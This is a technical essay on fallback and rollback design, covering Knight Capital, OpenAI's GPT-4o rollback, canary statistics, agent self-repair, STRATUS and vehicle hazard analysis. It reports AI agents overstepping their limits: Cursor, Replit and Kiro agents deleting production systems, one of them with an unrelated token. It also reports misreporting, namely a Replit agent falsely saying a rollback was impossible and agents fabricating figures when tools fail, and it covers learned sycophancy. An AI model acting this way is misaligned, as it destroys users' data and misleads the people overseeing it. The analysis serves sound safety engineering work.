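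Many companies that use AI also can't apply Gabrielson's preferred remedy, which is to make the main system more reliable. Amazon can do this with its own database, but a small firm that rents access to a language model doesn't control the servers the model runs on. A backup from another supplier may be the firm's only protection against an outage.

Whether a firm should switch to a weaker model depends mainly on how much harm a bad answer would do compared with no answer. A travel site loses little if the weaker model suggests a dull itinerary. A hospital that uses a model to check drug doses may be better off with a message telling staff to check by hand, because they might trust the backup as much as the model it replaced. Any firm that does switch has to limit how much traffic it sends to the backup and stop retrying when the backup is also slow or failing.

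### When an earlier version is safe

Rollback is attractive because many failures follow a change. About 45 per cent of the triggers that Huang and colleagues identified were engineering errors such as faulty releases, or older bugs that nobody had noticed. A rollback can remove a faulty release, but an older bug may be present in the previous version too. Three conditions have to hold:

- The old version still fits the current data, the programs that connect to it, and what its users now do with it.
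- It can read whatever the new version has stored.
- The fault is in the version that the rollback removes.

The first condition becomes less likely to hold over time, because other teams change their programs to suit the new version and users build their work around its features. The old version also still has any security holes that the new one fixed.

An earlier version of a model may be unable to read data that a newer version stored. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 can read the reasoning blocks (the stored record of a model's reasoning) that Claude Fable 5 produced, but Fable 5 can't read those from Fable 5.1. Anthropic's service removes blocks that a model can't read, so a developer who upgrades and then goes back gets no error message, but the conversations continue without the reasoning from the time in between. In ordinary databases, engineers deal with this by first releasing a version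 that can read both the old and new formats, and only later starting to write the new format.

Removing a release may not end a failure, even if the release caused it. In three of the incidents that Huang and colleagues list, engineers rolled back a configuration change. Each time they also took other measures, such as restarting servers or shedding load, which makes sense if the overload was by then sustaining itself.

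### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The third condition was not met at Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. Its system was conventional trading software, and its staff rolled it back by hand. This account comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

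Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. The router still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

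In July 2012 the firm prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code replaced Power Peg and reused its flag, a marker that had once activated the old function when it appeared on an order. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the check that should have stopped it no longer worked.

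Staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began to run Power Peg too. If orders were spread evenly, the share reaching faulty code rose from one in eight to all of them.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight was left with billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares and lost over $460 million. The SEC's order does not include a figure for how much of the loss came after the rollback.

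Going back to the old code was a mistake, because the new code was sound and the old code no longer fitted the orders after the flag's meaning changed. The mistake was understandable, since the trouble had started on the new code's first day. An automatic rule that removes a release when errors rise would also have restored the old code. Comparing the eight servers would have shown that only the one without the update was malfunctioning.

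Stopping the router would have been safe whichever version was at fault. Knight had no procedure for doing so, and the SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it.

Knight had lost money on its recovery arrangements before. In October 2011 it used test data for a weekend disaster recovery exercise. Nobody made sure that one trading desk was back to normal afterwards, so the desk was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, Knight then fixed that particular problem without asking more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders.

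### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and, for the last row, from a post by Altman that appears in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

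| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as intended, and late that night changes its system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback |
| Tuesday 29 April | The rollback is complete for free users, with paying users still to follow |

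OpenAI took about three days from the start of the release to detect the problem. The change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, quickly reduced much of the harm. The full rollback took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Even when an automatic fallback correctly starts a rollback, people can be left using the faulty version for another day.

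Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But its automated tests generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users in the trial liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

One cause of the fault may also have made it harder to detect. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks this probably favoured agreeable answers. The trial used the same kind of ratings to compare the versions, so a model that had learned to please users would have done well in a trial of any size. An automatic rollback rule based on those ratings would have kept the new version. In an earlier post, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on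 short-term feedback".

This rollback met the main conditions because the update was at fault and users had been working with the previous version until a few days earlier. But it could not undo the effects of advice that people had already followed. Stored conversations and memories can also remain after the model that influenced them is replaced. OpenAI found that, in some cases, ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

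OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when they are hard to measure and the trial results look good. It also plans to let volunteers test some versions before release. Volunteers may notice a strange tone, but there are too few of them to reveal a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

### What an automatic threshold can detect

Many companies first give a new version to a small share of users and roll it back automatically if it performs worse than the old one. The software needs enough requests to distinguish a real difference from chance. If p₁ and p₂ are the error rates of the two versions and p̄ is their average, the number of requests needed for each version is roughly

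n ≈ 16 · p̄(1 − p̄) / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 16 comes from the common choices of an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size (the test's power) and a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none (its significance level). The corresponding values of the normal distribution are 0.84 and 1.96, and 2 × (0.84 + 1.96)² is 15.7.

If the error rate rises from 1 to 1.5 per cent, p̄ is 0.0125 and the difference is 0.005, so each version needs about 7,900 requests. The table also shows how long it takes to collect them if the service receives a million requests a day and 1 per cent go to the trial.

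| Change in the new version | Requests needed per version | Time at 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Errors rise from 1% to 2% | 2,400 | 6 hours |
| Errors rise from 1% to 1.5% | 7,900 | 19 hours |
| A harm rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 240,000 | 24 days |
| A harm rises from 1 to 2 in 100,000 | 2.4 million | 240 days |

A trial release can therefore catch common errors within a day, but it will usually miss rare harms. If a version harms 2 users in 100,000, a one-day trial of 10,000 requests will produce an average of 0.2 cases. There is an 82 per cent chance that it will produce none, in which case the software would probably move on to a full release.

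If the engineers already know the old version's rate precisely from months of use, the new version needs only about a million requests, which still takes 100 days. Giving it more traffic shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of people harmed per request. With half of all requests, the new version handles 2.4 million in five days and harms 48 people on average, compared with 24 for the same number of requests to the old version.

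Checking more often also produces more false alarms. Suppose the software tests each hour's requests separately. A new version that is no worse than the old one then has a 2.5 per cent chance each hour of appearing significantly worse, and a 46 per cent chance of doing so at least once in a day. Each false alarm starts a needless rollback, which still has to meet all the conditions for a rollback. A stricter threshold prevents most of these alarms, but the test then needs more requests to detect a real fault.

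The calculation also assumes that the software detects harms as they happen. It can count server errors, but a person has to judge whether an answer was dangerous, and some harms appear only weeks later. People therefore tend to discover rare harms after the new version has been in use for months. By then it has stored a great deal of data, and developers have adapted other programs to it, so going back is harder. A company that wants to be able to go back has to maintain the old version and check regularly that it still works with current data. It can also investigate each serious case as it is reported, because a single conversation log may reveal a fault that would take most of a year to show up in the error rates.

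## AI agents that undo or repair their own work

Unlike the fallbacks described so far, which follow steps written in advance, an AI agent that repairs its own work chooses the steps when something goes wrong. Suppose a user asks an agent for a sales report and the database rejects the agent's query. The agent receives the error message, and its language model produces a diagnosis, such as a misspelt column name. The agent can then correct the query and try again, get the figures from another source, reverse one of its earlier changes, or restore a saved copy. It should check that the result is right before reporting back.

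*Bench2Robust* (2026), a framework for testing how agents cope with failing tools, reduces an agent's choice to retrying, switching to an alternative, or giving up and passing the problem on. Developers can decide some of this in advance. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), one Google add-on retries a failed tool up to three times and gives the model guidance on what went wrong, but the model still writes each new attempt.

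An engineer can calculate in advance the speeds and distances at which a car's emergency stop is safe. An AI agent's recovery action isn't known until the agent produces it, so nobody can list the conditions under which it is safe. An agent with 20 commands can form 3.2 million different sequences of five, before counting the files and databases it might apply them to. A designer can control which commands the agent can run and whether someone can reverse them afterwards.

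### What an agent can take back

An agent can undo some actions exactly. If it has edited a file, it can restore the saved original, provided nobody has used the edited version in the meantime. It can only compensate for other actions, with a second action that offsets the first. A refund compensates for a payment, but the customer has been without the money for some days and the shop may have lost a card fee. Some actions, such as sending a message or deleting the last backup, are irreversible.

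For tasks with many steps, engineers use a technique called a saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. Each step has a compensating step, and if the task fails, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adopts sagas for AI agents, which make a new plan after the compensating steps have run. For example, an agent books a flight, then a hotel, and finds that the connecting train is full, so it cancels the hotel, then the flight, and looks for other dates.

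The cancellations can fail too. If an agent has ten steps to reverse and each cancellation has a 1 per cent chance of failing, about one recovery in ten stops partway. It therefore helps to leave irreversible steps until last, when little can still go wrong, but this isn't always possible. For example, an agent may have to e-mail a supplier to learn whether the rest of the plan will work.

### A restore that loses orders

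Restoring a database from a snapshot is an exact undo only if nothing else has changed the data since the snapshot was taken. Suppose an online shop receives ten orders a minute and saves a snapshot of its database at 2:00 p.m. At 2:40 p.m., an agent updating the catalogue overwrites the correct prices with wrong ones. The agent detects the mistake at 3:00 p.m. and restores the snapshot. The restore takes six minutes, and the shop stays open during it.

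The prices are right again, and the website works. But the restore has erased every order since 2:00 p.m., including those that arrived while it was running. If orders arrive at rate r, the snapshot is a minutes old and the restore takes d minutes, the loss is

r × (a + d) = 10 × (60 + 6) = 660 orders

Only 260 of these came in after the faulty update. The agent has deleted 400 orders that had nothing wrong with them.

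The payment company still has the money from all 660 customers. Stock counts have returned to their 2:00 p.m. level, so the shop will sell some items twice. If order numbers also restart from that point, new customers will get numbers that already appear on other people's receipts.

| Recovery | Effect on orders | Work left |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the snapshot with the shop open | 660 lost | Match 660 payments to customers and rebuild their orders |
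| Close the shop, save the current database, then restore | 600 missing but saved, about 60 customers turned away | Copy the 600 orders back and check the last 200 for wrong prices |
| Load the snapshot separately and copy back only the prices | None lost | Check 260 orders for wrong prices |

Saving the current database first is a good rule even when the agent's diagnosis is correct, because it makes the restore reversible. Copying back only the prices is better still, but the agent has to know exactly what the faulty update changed. If its diagnosis were wrong, it would leave some of the damage in place.

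### PocketOS: a repair in the wrong environment

In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, had to restore a three-month-old backup after an AI agent deleted its database, as its founder, Jer Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment service Stripe still had them on record and kept billing them.

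The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 April it was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, and found that some login credentials didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, using an access token from a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token gave access to the whole account. A single request deleted the volume, which held the production database that customers were using.

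Crane writes that the deletion also erased the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. The company also kept copies at another site, and it recovered all the data. The recovery was still unfinished when Crane published his account, after waiting 30 hours.

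They also disagree about the token. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be restricted, while Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds of token but concedes that the steps for creating one didn't make the right choice obvious. In both accounts, three things a safe repair depends on went unchecked: which environment the volume belonged to, what the token allowed, and whether the backups would survive the deletion.

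When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging, which he calls a confession. A language model composes such an explanation afterwards from the conversation it can see, so the explanation is weak evidence of what produced the deletion. The request to Railway, which both sides agree on, is better evidence. Crane also points out that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. He concludes that the limits have to be in the access tokens and the hosting service, where an agent can't ignore them.

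Railway already gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion. It now applies the same delay to deletions by software, and also delays deleting the backups. Until the delay ends, the deletion can be undone exactly. That would have been long enough for Crane, who noticed the loss within minutes. But at a firm that closes for the weekend, a deletion on Friday afternoon would become final on Sunday afternoon, before anyone was back at work.

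The delay also covers only one way of losing data. Another Railway customer, who posted as docrocket-mad in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, lost all tables to a command inside the database, which for the owner is much the same as losing the volume. It is unclear whether an agent issued the command. The customer asked for the offsite copies that had saved PocketOS. A reply explained that these copies protect against the deletion of a volume, but this volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid command.

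### Replit: wrong advice about the rollback

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was testing an AI agent from the software company Replit when it deleted his production database. He had declared a code freeze, which Vanlightly describes as an instruction not to touch anything. The agent told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database. Lemkin tried one anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces.

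Fortune (2025) reports instead that he recovered the data manually, and that he suspected the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. The data would have stayed lost if he had believed the agent. It is unclear whether the deletion was an attempted repair, but the wrong advice was a failure of recovery. After an agent makes a mistake, people should test the backup rather than ask the agent about it.

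Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data and called the deletion "unacceptable". Again, nothing had checked which environment the action would affect. Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically and announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to NDTV, Masad also said that users could restore a backup with one click and promised an investigation.

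According to the description that The Stack quotes, a one-click Replit rollback also removes the user's later edits, later database changes and the agent's record of the conversation. Without that record, the agent has no trace of the mistake and may repeat it.

### Kiro: a disputed outage at Amazon

The third case comes from unnamed sources. According to The Standard, the Financial Times reported that Amazon Web Services engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes in mid-December 2025. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system used by customers was down for 13 hours. An employee in the same report, quoted by The Decoder, said engineers had let an agent resolve an issue without intervention and called the outages "entirely foreseeable".

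Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and says the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions. It denies that there was a second outage. In its reply, Amazon does not say whether Kiro deleted the environment or how long the service was down, so the dispute is mostly about who or what was to blame.

Both accounts are consistent with an excessive permission. Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person working manually, could have caused the same problem with the same access. That is true, but a tool or person with permission to delete something still has to choose to do it. Deleting and recreating an environment is a reasonable repair when nobody is using it and engineers can rebuild it from a written specification. If the newspaper is right, Kiro did this to a service that customers were using. Amazon has since made peer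 review mandatory for production access, so a second person can object.

Three publicised cases are too few to show how often such repairs go wrong. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026, summarised in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, 2026) found 547 confirmed safety failures of coding agents among 16,586 reported issues. Over 65 per cent of these failures occurred during bug fixing or setup, but that may only reflect how much time coding agents spend on those tasks.

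### Checkpoints, dry runs and transactions

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, records of an agent's progress from which it can resume after a crash. *MatOS* (2026) lists LangGraph, which stores checkpoints, and DeepSeek's agent software, which keeps a log of events that it can replay. Checkpoints and logs restore the agent's place in its task but don't undo its effects on the outside world. If an agent sends an invoice, then crashes and resumes from a checkpoint saved before the invoice was sent, it may send another one.

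A dry run simulates a command without carrying it out. It can reveal a misspelt name or a missing permission, but a command may be valid and still be a mistake. A dry run of the PocketOS deletion would probably have passed, because the token was valid and the volume existed.

A transaction groups several steps so that either all of them take effect or none do. Databases have used transactions for decades, and they can hide half-finished changes from other users until the transaction is complete. A running cloud service can't hide them as easily, because customers notice if a repair shuts down a program for even a minute.

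### How STRATUS limits a failed repair

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of a transaction to agents that repair cloud services without human help. It divides the work among four agents. Two detect and diagnose the fault and are only allowed to read data. A third carries out repairs, and the fourth undoes them.

The design measures how bad the state s of the service is with a single number:

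μ(s) = w₁·A + w₂·V + w₃·L

Here A is the number of active alerts, V is the number of broken service commitments and L is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a total crash counts as infinitely severe. Before a repair, STRATUS records the current state. It then runs the planned commands and measures the severity again. If the severity has not risen, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise, it undoes them all.

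| Repair | Severity before, during and after | Decision | Severity left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move work off a machine | 12, 18, 9 | Keep | 9 |
| Upgrade a program | 15, 22, 11 | Keep | 11 |
| Install a faulty version | 15, 24, 30 | Undo | 15 |

Chen and colleagues call the resulting guarantee "transactional non-regression", meaning that between repairs, the severity never exceeds its level when the agents first detected the failure. Their proof is that STRATUS keeps only repairs that have not raised the severity, and undoing any other repair returns the service to its earlier state.

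This assumes that only one agent at a time can change the service and that the undo restores the recorded state exactly. To meet the second assumption, STRATUS keeps a stack of changes and reverses the latest first. It rejects commands it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. STRATUS also limits each repair to 20 commands, which shortens the time the service is at risk, but the proof doesn't depend on this limit.

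The guarantee does not cover the middle of a repair, so in the last row of the table, customers experience severities of 24 and 30 before the undo. The proof also assumes that only the agents change the service. In practice, a fault can spread while the agents are still reading logs, and an engineer or another program may alter the same settings. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect undo remains difficult where applications hold their own data or interact with outside systems, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

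The severity number also covers only the harms that someone included in it. In the shop example, the restore clears the alerts and leaves every machine healthy, so the rule would keep the restore despite the 660 lost orders. A designer could add a count of missing orders to the formula, but would have to anticipate that loss.

### What the undo contributed

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on AIOpsLab, a benchmark that injects faults into emulated cloud services. The benchmark has 13 problems in which an agent must repair the service. The table compares STRATUS with the benchmark's own agent and with two reduced versions of STRATUS, all using GPT-4o.

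| Agent | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab's own agent | 6 of 13 | 223 s |
| STRATUS with a single attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 s |
| STRATUS with retries but no undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 s |
| STRATUS with undo and retries | 9 of 13 | 812 s |

STRATUS's lead of three problems over AIOpsLab's agent could be chance, since there were so few problems. The comparison among versions of STRATUS is more convincing. Its first plan solved only two problems, and retrying from whatever state a failed repair had left solved just one more. The undo let each new attempt start from the original fault, without the damage from earlier attempts. With each of two other models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, the full system solved only three problems, so safe retries don't replace a good diagnosis.

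On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems (50 per cent), while the published success rate for the benchmark's own agent was 9.2 per cent. But in eight problems STRATUS took advantage of a flaw in the test, because the injected faults disappeared when it restarted the failing programs. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not work against lasting faults such as a wrong setting or defective hardware. The ITBench result is therefore poor evidence that STRATUS can repair real services.

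### How agents respond to failing tools

STRATUS can undo a repair only after it detects that the repair has failed. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) measured how often agents detect failures in their tools. It tested four agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, injected nine types of fault, and compared the final answer from each of over 2,100 runs with the correct one. An answer counted as fabricated if it presented wrong or unsupported values as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that it couldn't get the data or gave no result.

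The agents recovered in 46 per cent of the runs, fabricated in 17 per cent and failed honestly in the rest. The recovery rate ranged from 19 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to 68 per cent for DeepSeek-V4. The type of fault explained more of the variation in fabrication than the model did.

| Injected fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of the data returned | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
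| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Time-out | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. There was no error message, so nothing triggered a recovery. The 38.3 per cent fabrication rate for this fault probably understates the danger, because in over a quarter of the runs the output had nothing to cut, so the data stayed complete. If all the fabrications came from runs with incomplete data, the rate in those runs was about 56 per cent.

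An agent that checks its own repair can repeat the mistake it made in the repair. If it restores only the first half of a table and then reads back only that half, it won't notice that the rest is missing. Comparing the number of rows with a count from before the repair would catch this, as long as the count comes from a source the fault hasn't affected.

Kaynar and colleagues also tried a monitor that combines a stronger language model with ordinary code. The code checks whether the figures in an answer appear in the tools' output and recalculates totals. The monitor raised correct recovery to 56 per cent and reduced fabrication to 11 per cent, but with incomplete data fabrication fell only to 32 per cent. The monitor starts after a visible error, and in 224 of 324 runs with incomplete data it never acted. The code couldn't help either, because the agent had correctly added up the rows it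 received. An instruction not to invent values reduced fabrication overall, but not when data was incomplete.

Advising agents on how to recover from errors does not reliably help. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) injected tool errors while agents worked with files and issues in an isolated copy of GitLab, a platform for software projects, and checked the final state of the project as well as the agents' replies. The main comparison had 1,944 planned runs. Relative to a neutral reminder, recovery advice changed the success rate by −8.3, 0 and +1.1 percentage points in three comparisons, but missing results make the last two inconclusive. A revised version of the advice raised success by about ten percentage points on six related tasks. The gain came with the weaker model GPT-4o mini, since two stronger models already completed every recoverable case.

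Better models can also be better at getting past a restriction. In most of the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, an agent couldn't change the permissions on a file it was unable to read. When they let agents change the permissions, DeepSeek-V4's success on those tasks rose from 10 to 82 per cent, while the small Llama model reached only 4 per cent. Making the file readable was the right repair in the test. At PocketOS, the agent also got around an access problem, using a token meant for something else. A "permission denied" error rarely shows whether someone made a mistake or meant to keep the agent out. A developer can let an agent repair permissions in its own working folder, where a wrong guess does little harm, and require a person's approval everywhere else.

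## Hazard analysis of a fallback on paper

Engineers can look for gaps in a fallback before they build it by working through a description of the system and asking how it could do harm. An analysis of normal operation often lists the fallback as the remedy, as in "if the cameras fail, the car stops". To analyze the fallback, engineers start from that remedy and ask how stopping the car could fail or do harm. They commonly use four methods, at least for vehicles.

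| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Fallback gaps it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) | A design description, part by part | How each part can fail, with what effect, and a priority | Harm with nothing broken; several failures at once |
| Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) | The vehicle's functions and the situations it drives in | Rated hazards and safety goals | A fallback that harms people while working as specified; many vehicles at once |
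| ISO 21448 | The intended behaviour and the known limits of sensors and software | Conditions that lead to harm, and measures against them | Limits that matter only after a fault |
| System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) | Losses to prevent, and a diagram of who or what controls what | Unsafe commands, their causes and constraints on them | Anything left off the diagram; how likely each case is |

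### Failure modes and effects

FMEA works upwards from the parts. The analyst lists how each part can fail and rates each failure's severity, likelihood and chance of detection, usually from 1 to 10. The analyst then multiplies the three ratings to get a "risk priority number" (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*).

Multiplying the ratings for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection can push a fallback down the list. Suppose a valve that only the emergency stop uses is rated 10 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 4 for difficulty of detection, giving a product of 80. A seat heater rated 4, 7 and 3 gets 84 and ranks higher. But the valve never moves in ordinary driving, so nobody would notice if it stuck. An engineer who takes that into account raises the detection rating to 9 and the product to 180.

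FMEA would have helped less with the Cruise crash, in which Exponent found no hardware or software fault. An analyst could have listed "collision detector reports the wrong side" as a failure, but FMEA gives little reason to list it for a detector that meets its specification.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

A HARA starts from what the vehicle does. It is part of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard on malfunctioning electronics. Engineers list the functions, ask how each could malfunction, and combine the resulting hazards with driving situations. They then give each combination three ratings:

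- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal ones);
- exposure, from E0 to E4, for how often the vehicle is in that situation;
- controllability, from C0 to C3, where C3 means that the driver or other people can hardly avoid the harm.

A look-up table turns the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines how rigorous the engineering has to be. If no rating is zero, the table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is rated QM, which means ordinary quality management is enough. Each hazard with an ASIL leads to a safety goal, a top-level requirement.

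ISO 26262 also uses the term "safe state", as *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) notes. A team that calls its fallback mode a safe state from the outset has assumed what it was supposed to establish.

### Safe Halt

Companies rarely publish their hazard analyses and risk assessments (HARAs). Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) published a complete one in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*. It covers a vehicle that shields roadworks on the hard shoulders of German motorways. The unmanned vehicle follows the work vehicle at up to 12 km/h. When it exceeds its design limits, it switches to a mode called Safe Halt and brakes to a standstill.

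One row of the analysis covers a failure of Safe Halt itself, in which speed control doesn't stop the vehicle (the malfunction "no stop"). The vehicle's perception of its surroundings is off in this mode, so if it keeps rolling it may drift into the right-hand lane. In the scenario, a convoy of lorries is driving in that lane. The first lorry swerves, and the second, whose driver couldn't see past the first, touches the vehicle. The team rated severity S2 because the vehicles touch only slightly, though at very different speeds. They rated exposure E4 because every deployment uses Safe Halt, and controllability C2 because the drift is slow enough for most drivers to react. The ratings add up to 8, which gives ASIL B, and the resulting safety goal is "Deceleration to standstill must be ensured." A parallel row with cars instead of lorries has a higher severity and better controllability, and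 also gets ASIL B.

Perception is presumably off because a stationary vehicle doesn't need it. If the brakes work, the vehicle moves without perception for only 0.8 seconds, the time it takes to stop from 12 km/h at 4 m/s². If they fail, it can drift sideways at about 0.4 metres per second, moving a metre towards the traffic in 2.5 seconds. A lorry at 80 km/h covers 56 metres in that time. The safety goal relies on the brakes to address this hazard, but keeping perception on until the vehicle has stopped would also address it.

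The B rating also depends on the drift being slow. Other rows cover a vehicle that swerves at full steering lock, which other drivers can hardly avoid, and these are rated ASIL D. The team therefore set a separate goal that limits the steering angle. If one fault disabled both that limit and the brakes, the rating for Safe Halt would be too low.

Stolte and colleagues also rated a Safe Halt that starts when it shouldn't. On a motorway slip lane it gets only QM, because drivers there are slow or already braking. But it gets ASIL B when a person is driving the vehicle to the site, sometimes at up to 90 km/h. The team assumed a driver 35 metres behind who reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². By the formulas of the two-car example, this driver stays at least 21 metres clear if the vehicle brakes at Safe Halt's 4 m/s². The driver would hit the vehicle if it braked at more than about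 5.7 m/s², which is consistent with the stricter rating for unintended full braking, C3 and ASIL C.

A Safe Halt that fails to start when it should is also rated ASIL B. The analysis thus covers a needless trigger, a missed trigger and a failed action, but it hardly covers what happens afterwards. When the radio link breaks, the vehicle stops on the hard shoulder with its warning lights on, and the analysis lists this as "No Hazard". That is reasonable for a vehicle meant to stand on hard shoulders, but the same entry in the analysis of a family car would hide the problem that Kröger and Brettin raised.

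The experts needed several rounds to agree, even for a vehicle this slow. They warn that relying on expert knowledge alone can lead to missed scenarios "and thus to building unsafe systems".

### When nothing malfunctions

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so it doesn't cover a fallback that does what its designers specified in a situation where doing so is harmful. ISO 21448 was written for such cases and deals with "functional insufficiencies", such as a sensor that can't detect objects close to the bumper or a rule that leaves out a case. Engineers look for conditions in which an insufficiency causes harm, then change the design, restrict its use or test further. Koopman puts the Cruise crash in this category.

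Analyses under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can both miss a hazard in a fallback. Suppose a front camera fails and the car pulls over using its side cameras, which are poor at recognising kerbs in the rain. The ISO 26262 team is satisfied because the car handled the malfunction correctly. The ISO 21448 team has considered rain, but only with all cameras working. To find the hazard, somebody has to go through the list of limitations again for each fault that starts a fallback.

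### Four questions about "pull over after a collision"

STPA starts from commands instead of parts. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* bases it on the view that accidents can also come from unsafe interactions between components, "none of which may have failed". Waymo wrote in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that it had found the method important for complex systems, alongside FMEA and others.

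*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four steps. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions and works out how each could occur. For the pullover, the loss is an injury. The hazards are that the car moves while someone is under it or touching it, or that it is stopped where traffic may hit it. The controller is the driving software, which relies on the collision detector, the object tracker, the wheel sensors and sometimes a remote assistant. In the third step, the analyst asks four standard questions about the pullover command.

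| Question | When "pull over" is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed? | After a light bump, the car stands in a fast lane with passengers inside |
| Given when harmful? | Someone is under the car, caught on it, lying between it and the kerb or climbing out of it; or a wheel is damaged |
| Too early, too late or out of order? | The car moves before anyone or anything has checked around it, or after firefighters have begun to work beneath it |
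| Stopped too soon or continued too long? | The car halts across a bicycle lane, or goes on looking for a space with something dragging underneath |

The late case is realistic. According to Koopman, emergency workers reached the Cruise car eight minutes after the crash and asked the remote staff, through the car's own connection, to keep it where it was until they had freed the woman.

Each answer should name the controller, the command and the context. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas and Leveson, 2023) gives the example of a computer that commands a shift to "park" while the vehicle is moving. Here, one answer would be "the driving software commands a pullover while a person is under the car".

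In the fourth step, the analyst asks why the software would do that. Its data about the person may be wrong because the person is too close for the lidars to detect or because the tracker has dropped them. The correct information may exist but never reach the part of the software that selects the action. An assistant's warning may arrive late. This step would have mattered most for Cruise, because it covers the case where a detector places the impact on the wrong side of the vehicle.

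The causes can then be turned into conditions. Before the car moves:

- every person tracked shortly before the impact is accounted for;
- a sensor that doesn't depend on the tracker shows the space under and beside the car to be clear;
- the recorded point of impact agrees with the reason the car braked;
- the doors are closed, and the wheels, steering and brakes work;
- the car has a better place to go and a free path to it;
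- no assistant or emergency worker has told it to stay.

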